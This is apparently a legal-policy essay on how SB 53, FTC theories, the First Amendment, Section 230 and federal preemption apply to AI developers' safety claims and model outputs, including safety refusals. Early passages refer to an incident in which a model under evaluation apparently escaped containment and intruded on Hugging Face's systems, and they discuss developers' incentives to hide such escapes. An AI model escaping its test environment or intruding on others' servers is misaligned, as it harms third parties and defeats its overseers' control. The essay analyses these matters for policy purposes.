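The caption of California's complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. The state could still use an SB 53 violation as the basis for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law's "unlawful" branch. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe, but that would not rule out a violation. A statement that a company tests dangerous models securely may describe how it manages catastrophic risk, and it can be false before any catastrophe happens. OpenAI would reply that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for doing so. That defense makes SB 53 more lenient toward an honest developer than the Unfair Competition Law.

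In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model with high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). Under ordinary deception law, a company is liable if one of two reasonable meanings is false, but under SB 53, an ambiguous promise can help a developer show that it acted in good faith. SB 53 also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish but lets them decide what to put in them, as Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) points out, so a vague framework is safer for the developer than a precise one.

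SB 53's reporting rules are narrower than its rule on false statements. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. KQED concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack, because the law generally covers incidents that injure people or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Even a required report goes to the state rather than the public. A developer can therefore face penalties under SB 53 for falsely describing an escape that the law did not require it to disclose.

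In August OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply. He also thought the rules might be necessary. The state could reduce the disadvantage to smaller competitors by requiring monitoring only for models with dangerous abilities, whatever the size of the developer.

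### More accurate or merely quieter

Critics of these cases can point out that the companies sued are the ones that disclosed failures. Shortly after the Hugging Face attack, KQED reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed failures to contain a model, and they are also the two that the FTC has named. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had similar incidents without disclosing them, or they may have had none. Even in its 2023 demand, the FTC used OpenAI's candor against it by asking about complaints of harms that the company had listed as "safety challenges" in its GPT-4 system card.

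A hypothetical example shows why a developer might hide an escape. Suppose a developer that discloses one has a 50% chance of facing a case that costs it $40 million, for an expected loss of $20 million. If the developer hides the escape, it has a 5% chance of being found out and facing a case that costs $100 million because of the concealment. Its expected loss is then only $5 million. To reverse the incentive, an enforcer would have to raise the cost of a discovered concealment above $400 million or the chance of discovery above 20%.

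Different legal theories discourage different kinds of speech. A deception claim penalizes assurances, so a company that fears one will say less about how secure its tests are. The public loses little if the assurances had no good basis. An honest incident report is not deceptive, but an enforcer can use it as evidence for an unfairness or nuisance claim. Those claims cover harm to bystanders better than deception claims do, but they are also more likely to discourage developers from admitting what went wrong.

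Companies can't stay completely silent, however. Business customers ask how a supplier tests its products and may go elsewhere if it won't answer. An outsider may also discover the incident first, as Hugging Face did. According to a Future of Life Institute assessment cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all already weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. Competition is a likelier cause than fear of a consumer protection suit, since those promises are expensive to keep.

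A duty to report would change developers' incentives to disclose more than a larger penalty for false claims would. California already requires companies to tell people about many data breaches, and it could require developers to report every escape that reaches someone else's system. Disclosure would then no longer single out the most candid company. In October the president's Super Intelligence Force announced an industry-wide mandate to report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi, but a statute would be harder for a later administration to drop. Enforcers could also promise a lower penalty to developers that report quickly and hand over their records. California disputes OpenAI's claim that it has been open, so their case may show what developers should have to do to qualify for the lower penalty.

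## Free speech, platform immunity and federal preemption

A company can also argue that an enforcer may not bring a case, whatever the company said or its model did. The First Amendment limits government regulation of speech. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. Federal law can also preempt, or override, state law. These defenses are weaker when a case concerns a company's own safety claims than when it concerns what a chatbot told its users.

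### Why a misleading advertisement has no protection

The Supreme Court began protecting advertising in the 1970s, mainly because buyers benefit from information about products and prices. Misleading advertisements don't provide that benefit. The Court also reasoned that the threat of liability is less likely to silence sellers than other speakers, because sellers need to advertise and can usually check facts about their own products. Under the test in *Central Hudson* (1980), the government may ban commercial speech that is misleading or concerns something illegal. To restrict other commercial speech, it must show that the restriction directly advances a substantial interest and is no broader than necessary.

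The government has much less power over false statements outside commerce. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about receiving military medals, even though the defendant had plainly lied about receiving one. A developer accused of deception therefore has good reason to argue that its statement was not commercial speech.

The simplest commercial speech only proposes a sale. *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) was a less obvious case, in which a condom maker wanted to mail out pamphlets about sexually transmitted disease. The Court held that the pamphlets were commercial speech because the company admitted they were advertisements, they referred to its products, and it had an economic motive for mailing them. No single feature would have been enough. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, infer from *Bolger* that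 speech can't be commercial without an economic motive. But the Court added in a footnote that it did not mean every feature had to be present.

### System cards and research posts

A system card has some of the features of commercial speech identified in *Bolger*. It names a product, and the company publishes it at launch, knowing that business customers will read it. But it doesn't propose a sale, and much of it reports research. A court might therefore treat a refusal rate that the sales team also quotes to customers as commercial speech, and a discussion of whether models can have hidden goals as scientific speech.

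Enforcers have a useful precedent in California. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike of using factories that mistreated workers, and the company denied it in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court held, 4–3, that the denials were commercial speech because Nike was a seller making factual statements about its own operations to an audience that included customers. The U.S. Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding it, and Nike settled. OpenAI's assurances about secure testing also describe its own operations. OpenAI could argue, as Nike did, that it would risk penalties for honest mistakes in a public debate while its critics would not.

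The best precedent for a developer sued over a research post is *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013). A drugmaker had paid for a study comparing treatments for premature babies' lungs, and a competitor called the published article false advertising. The Second Circuit rejected the claim, reasoning that conclusions about unsettled scientific questions are closer to opinions than to facts. A developer could make the same argument about a post concluding that its training method makes models more honest. However, the competitor had not alleged that anyone invented the data. A post that misstated how many tests the company ran, or left out the ones the model failed, would be much harder to defend.

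The FTC has already treated research posts as claims to consumers. In its July 2026 proposal on the accuracy of AI systems, it quoted a post about hallucinations in which OpenAI said it was "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable". Szóka and colleagues object that this is an aspiration. In the post's next sentence, which they reproduce, OpenAI admits that hallucinations remain very hard to eliminate. Someone who read both sentences is unlikely to think OpenAI was promising accuracy. An enforcer would do better to choose a specific factual claim from a post and show that the company repeated it to customers.

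Szóka and colleagues also argue that the FTC cannot base a deception claim on what a company says under government pressure, for example at a congressional hearing, because the usual presumption of materiality rests on a company's choice to advertise. This argument could help a developer that publishes a safety framework only because SB 53 requires one. But the developer still chose the wording, and losing the presumption only means that the enforcer has to prove the statement mattered to consumers.

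SB 53's own ban on misleading statements might be more vulnerable because it applies even when nobody is buying anything, so a developer could invoke *Alvarez*. California would answer that the speakers sell AI models and that officials rely on their statements about catastrophic risk. That answer seems stronger for a published framework than for an executive's remark at a conference.

The First Amendment also allows the government to regulate advertising claims about a product even when it cannot regulate the product's content. In *FTC v. Agora Financial* (2020), which Szóka and colleagues recount, a federal court considered advertisements for a book with a plan for reversing diabetes. The court declined to decide whether the plan had scientific support, but it found two of the advertising claims actionable. The publisher had said that the plan didn't involve changing one's diet, although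 part of it was about diet, and that science had proved it worked in 28 days, although there was no evidence of any such test. The court added that it would have had to examine claims about effectiveness if the company had sold a medical product or service. A chatbot that advises users about their own symptoms is more like a service than a book.

### Are a chatbot's answers speech?

Developers have a reasonable argument that the First Amendment protects their models' answers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to show, and in what order, as expression. Lower courts have treated search results similarly. In 2014, a federal court in New York rejected a suit against the Chinese search engine Baidu for hiding pro-democracy material. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that AI developers make similar editorial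 choices when they select training material and set policies for outputs.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, argue that users have their own right to receive a chatbot's answers, whoever or whatever composed them, so the argument doesn't depend on treating the model as a speaker.

The developer's claim to be the speaker is less certain. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, concurring in *Moody*, questioned whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a company leaves the decision to a large language model. A developer may train a model to be friendly and concise without knowing how it will respond to a particular teenager.

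*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) is the best-known ruling on whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with a companion chatbot. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. The judge accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech, but declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. The judge did not rule that the output was unprotected. Most of Garcia's claims went ahead, including one under Florida's consumer protection statute. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

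A later Supreme Court decision, *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026), helps developers somewhat. The Court held that a Colorado law limiting what licensed counselors may say in talk therapy regulated speech by viewpoint, as Sayyed explains. If a counselor's words to a paying client are speech, a company can argue that its chatbot's words are too. But the counselor was a person expressing a view, which was missing in Garcia's case. The Court also repeated that fraud is among the traditional categories of speech that the government may regulate more freely.

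Even if the First Amendment protected chatbot outputs, some cases about them could still proceed. The hardest precedent for enforcers is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit refused to hold the publisher liable for the book's errors. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as technical tools, much like a compass. A chatbot resembles the encyclopedia when it discusses the history of medicine, and the chart when it calculates a patient's insulin dose.

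ICLE argues that an unfairness case over inaccurate answers would treat speech as the injury. This objection is strong if the complaint is only that the answers were false or offensive, but weaker if an answer led someone to take a poisonous dose, because the injury is then physical. A court would still worry about making developers liable for every error, so an enforcer would have a better chance if it challenged a specific practice, such as ignoring repeated reports of the same dosing mistake.

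The remedy also affects the free speech question. Requiring a chatbot to show a crisis line during a conversation about suicide interferes with little expression. Barring all minors from a chatbot, as Florida has requested, would interfere with much more, because minors have a right to receive speech. ACLU (2026), the civil liberties group's comment on the FTC's proposal, distinguishes expressive uses of AI from conduct that the government may regulate. An agent's intrusion into another company's servers is conduct, so a free speech defense would do little to help OpenAI against California's claims about the intrusions themselves.

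In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) recalls that Ferguson, the FTC's chair, dissented when the agency referred a complaint about Snapchat's AI chatbot to the Justice Department. Ferguson wrote that the complaint against Snap, Snapchat's parent, used Section 5 in a way that conflicted directly with the First Amendment. Moriarty finds the dissent hard to reconcile with the FTC's newer willingness to police AI. But the FTC's complaint is not public, and if it attacked the chatbot's answers rather than Snap's claims about them, Ferguson's position would be more consistent than it looks. Three states have since challenged Snap's claims, accusing it of calling the chatbot safe for children when it gave a 13-year-old advice about sex with an adult.

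### Section 230 and who created the words

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". If someone posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the author but usually not the forum. The protection does not cover content that the service itself is "responsible, in whole or in part" for creating or developing.

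The FTC won a case on this point against Accusearch, which ran a website that sold confidential telephone records. Accusearch argued that outside researchers had supplied the records, but in 2009 the Tenth Circuit upheld the FTC's unfairness case because the company had paid the researchers to obtain exactly the records that made its business unlawful.

An AI company could argue that its model only rearranges what other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. This argument is plausible when a chatbot finds a restaurant review online and quotes it accurately. It is much weaker when the chatbot summarizes the review and adds an accusation of food poisoning that the reviewer never made, because nobody else provided those words. During a 2023 Supreme Court argument about YouTube's recommendations, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated text for this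 reason. His remark fits the statute's wording, though it was not a ruling.

Courts have had few occasions to decide whether Section 230 covers text that a model composes, partly because companies have not always raised the defense, and no appeals court appears to have decided the question. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the judge to dismiss Garcia's case. OpenAI did not rely on it in *Walters v. OpenAI*, where ChatGPT had told a journalist that a radio host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 because the journalist had seen warnings about errors and soon worked out that the story was false, and because the host had not shown negligence or any loss.

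Safety claims are simpler because the company writes them itself. The best example is *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024). Yolo's anonymous messaging app promised to ban users who harassed others and reveal their identities, but allegedly did neither when teenagers were bullied. The Ninth Circuit let claims based on the promise proceed because they concerned Yolo's own words. It dismissed claims that the app's design was defective because they would have made Yolo liable for its users' messages. An AI company would have trouble relying on that second holding if its own model wrote the harmful message.

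### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 to replace what the order called a patchwork of state AI rules with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for legislation to preempt them. It also directed the FTC to explain, within 90 days, when the agency's ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs".

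The order cannot override state law by itself. Congress can, and so can an agency that Congress has authorized to do so. But Congress had already declined to act. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a bill, and a later attempt to add one to a defense bill also failed, as Moriarty recounts.

The White House's main example was a Colorado law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets jobs, loans or housing. Colorado replaced it in May 2026 with a revised law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 and allows penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to PPC Land. The FTC says the new version "poses many of the same concerns".

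The FTC's response, *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on July 1, almost four months late. The agency stopped taking comments on July 31 and does not appear to have adopted a final version. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026), an entry in a database of regulations, lists the proposal as still in consultation.

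### The FTC's argument, premise by premise

The argument runs roughly as follows, drawing on the summary in ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), a law firm's critique:

1. AI companies have told consumers, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore reasonably expect outputs that serve the objectives they asked for or would expect, and they seldom check the answers.
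3. A company misleads consumers if it secretly steers a system toward some other objective, whatever its motive.
4. A company that does this to obey a state law still misleads them.
5. A state law that requires a company to deceive consumers conflicts with Section 5, so Section 5 preempts it.

The first premise depends on reading a promise into general marketing. Szóka and colleagues point out that in 1922 the *Encyclopedia Americana* promised accuracy and freedom from bias, and argue that the FTC could not have enforced that promise. In 2004 the agency's chairman declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he could not judge the slogan without judging the news. Moriarty notes that the premise also fits poorly with the FTC's refusal in the tractor case to treat complete silence as deceptive.

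For the second premise, the FTC relied on a report that only 8.7% of Claude users checked important facts in their conversations. This suggests that people trust the answers or are too busy to check them, but it doesn't show what they believe about the model's training. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argues instead that reasonable consumers expect companies to obey the law, including state laws against discrimination. It cites a poll in which 75% of respondents wanted companies to prove that AI systems used for decisions about jobs, loans and housing do not discriminate. But people can want such a rule without believing that products already follow it, so neither side has shown what consumers expect.

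Critics of the third premise argue that there is no unsteered model to compare with. After its first stage of training, a model only continues text, and developers must make many choices to turn it into something that answers questions. ZwillGen adds that correcting bias can improve accuracy. Early facial recognition worked well on white men and badly on other people until developers retrained it on a wider range of faces. These objections are good when a question has no single best answer, as with marriage advice, but they matter less if a company deliberately trains a model to give the wrong date for a battle.

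The premise also creates a free speech problem, because an official who decides which answers are distorted is judging their content. The FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026). That reply doesn't work for a general promise of objectivity, but it does work for some narrower claims. If a company advertises that it gives its chatbot no political instructions, an enforcer can check the claim by reading the instructions, without deciding whether any answer is true.

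The fourth premise is the least controversial. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the proposal, but they accept that obeying a state law does not excuse a violation of federal law.

The fifth is the weakest. ICLE, which favors uniform federal rules on AI, goes through each way in which federal law can preempt state law without saying so:

- **Occupying a field.** Congress may regulate a subject so thoroughly that it leaves no room for the states. But states have long enforced their own consumer protection laws alongside the FTC Act.
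- **Impossibility.** A company may be unable to obey both laws at once. ICLE knows of no state AI law that has this effect.
- **Obstacle.** A state law may frustrate what Congress was trying to do. ICLE thinks this argument fits worst of all, since a state can regulate AI without undermining the FTC Act's aims.

The FTC's own proposal also weakens the case for preemption, because it allows a company to avoid deception by disclosing what its model aims to do. Sayyed argues that a company could therefore change its outputs to satisfy Colorado, tell its users, and comply with both laws. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might call the state law an obstacle because some changes are difficult to disclose fully. But difficulty in disclosing a change is far from a conflict between the laws, particularly in a field where courts presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law. If a state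 law forces companies to alter protected speech, they can challenge it directly under the First Amendment.

EPIC objects that the FTC cannot preempt state law through a policy statement. The FTC may have avoided claiming that it could. It wrote only that federal law displaces state law "to the extent" that the two conflict, which is true of any federal law. Moriarty notes that Ferguson called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when Ferguson was Virginia's solicitor general.

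Even a final version would not bind a court, though a company under FTC investigation might follow it anyway. It would do little to stop the state suits against OpenAI, because punishing false safety claims does not require anyone to deceive. Florida's reliance on the federal children's privacy law also looks fairly safe from preemption. ICLE cites a 2022 Ninth Circuit ruling that the law did not preempt similar state claims against Google.

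### A refusal is also a steered answer

Developers train models to refuse some requests and to answer others cautiously. Sayyed points out that a user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal "has been steered away from her objective", as has a user whose answer reflects a hidden political aim. The FTC's proposal exempts limits on speech that the First Amendment does not protect and limits imposed for cybersecurity. Much safety training falls outside both exemptions, because publishing information about drug doses, extreme diets or dangerous chemicals is generally lawful.

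Suppose an adult wrestler asks a chatbot how athletes lose ten pounds of water in two days before a weigh-in. The company has trained the model not to describe rapid weight-loss methods, in order to protect people with eating disorders. The results below follow from the FTC's theory.

| What the chatbot does | If it discloses nothing else | If the reply also gives the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Low risk, because the wrestler can see that the answer is missing | Very low risk |
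| Describes gradual weight loss as if that were the whole answer | Highest risk for ordinary safety training, because the wrestler may think the answer is complete | Low risk, if the reply says that it leaves out rapid methods because they are dangerous |
| Falsely says that no athlete can lose so much | High risk, because the company has trained the model to mislead | Still risky, because a reason does not correct a false statement |

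The FTC wants disclosures that are prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a sentence in the terms of service would probably not be enough. A notice in the reply would also help the wrestler, who could then ask a doctor or coach. The company does not need to reveal exactly what triggers the safeguard. It could say, for instance, that it limits answers about hazardous biology.

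The government can more easily require a factual notice of this kind than an admission that the company has put ideology ahead of truth. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it may compel businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. A statement that a reply omits rapid methods fits that description, but the admission does not, because the company may sincerely believe that its choices make the answers better.

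The text of the proposal does not make ordinary safety training deceptive. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* quotes the FTC's concession that users may expect a system to "balance succinctness, clarity, relevance, accuracy and other objectives". Most people probably expect a chatbot to withhold some dangerous information, especially if its maker advertises it as safe. The FTC quotes Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". A company's safety claims could therefore help it against a charge of deception, by leading customers to expect refusals from the product.

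But the proposal does not clearly protect safety training either. It gives no test for separating an expected safeguard from a hidden agenda, and its examples of wrongdoing all concern aims such as "equity". A future commission could use the same theory against a model that answers cautiously about vaccines or guns. Sayyed recommends adding a sentence stating that safety training, and refusals consistent with a company's disclosed policies, do not violate Section 5. That would remove most of the uncertainty while leaving the FTC free to act against a company that secretly trains its model to deceive users.
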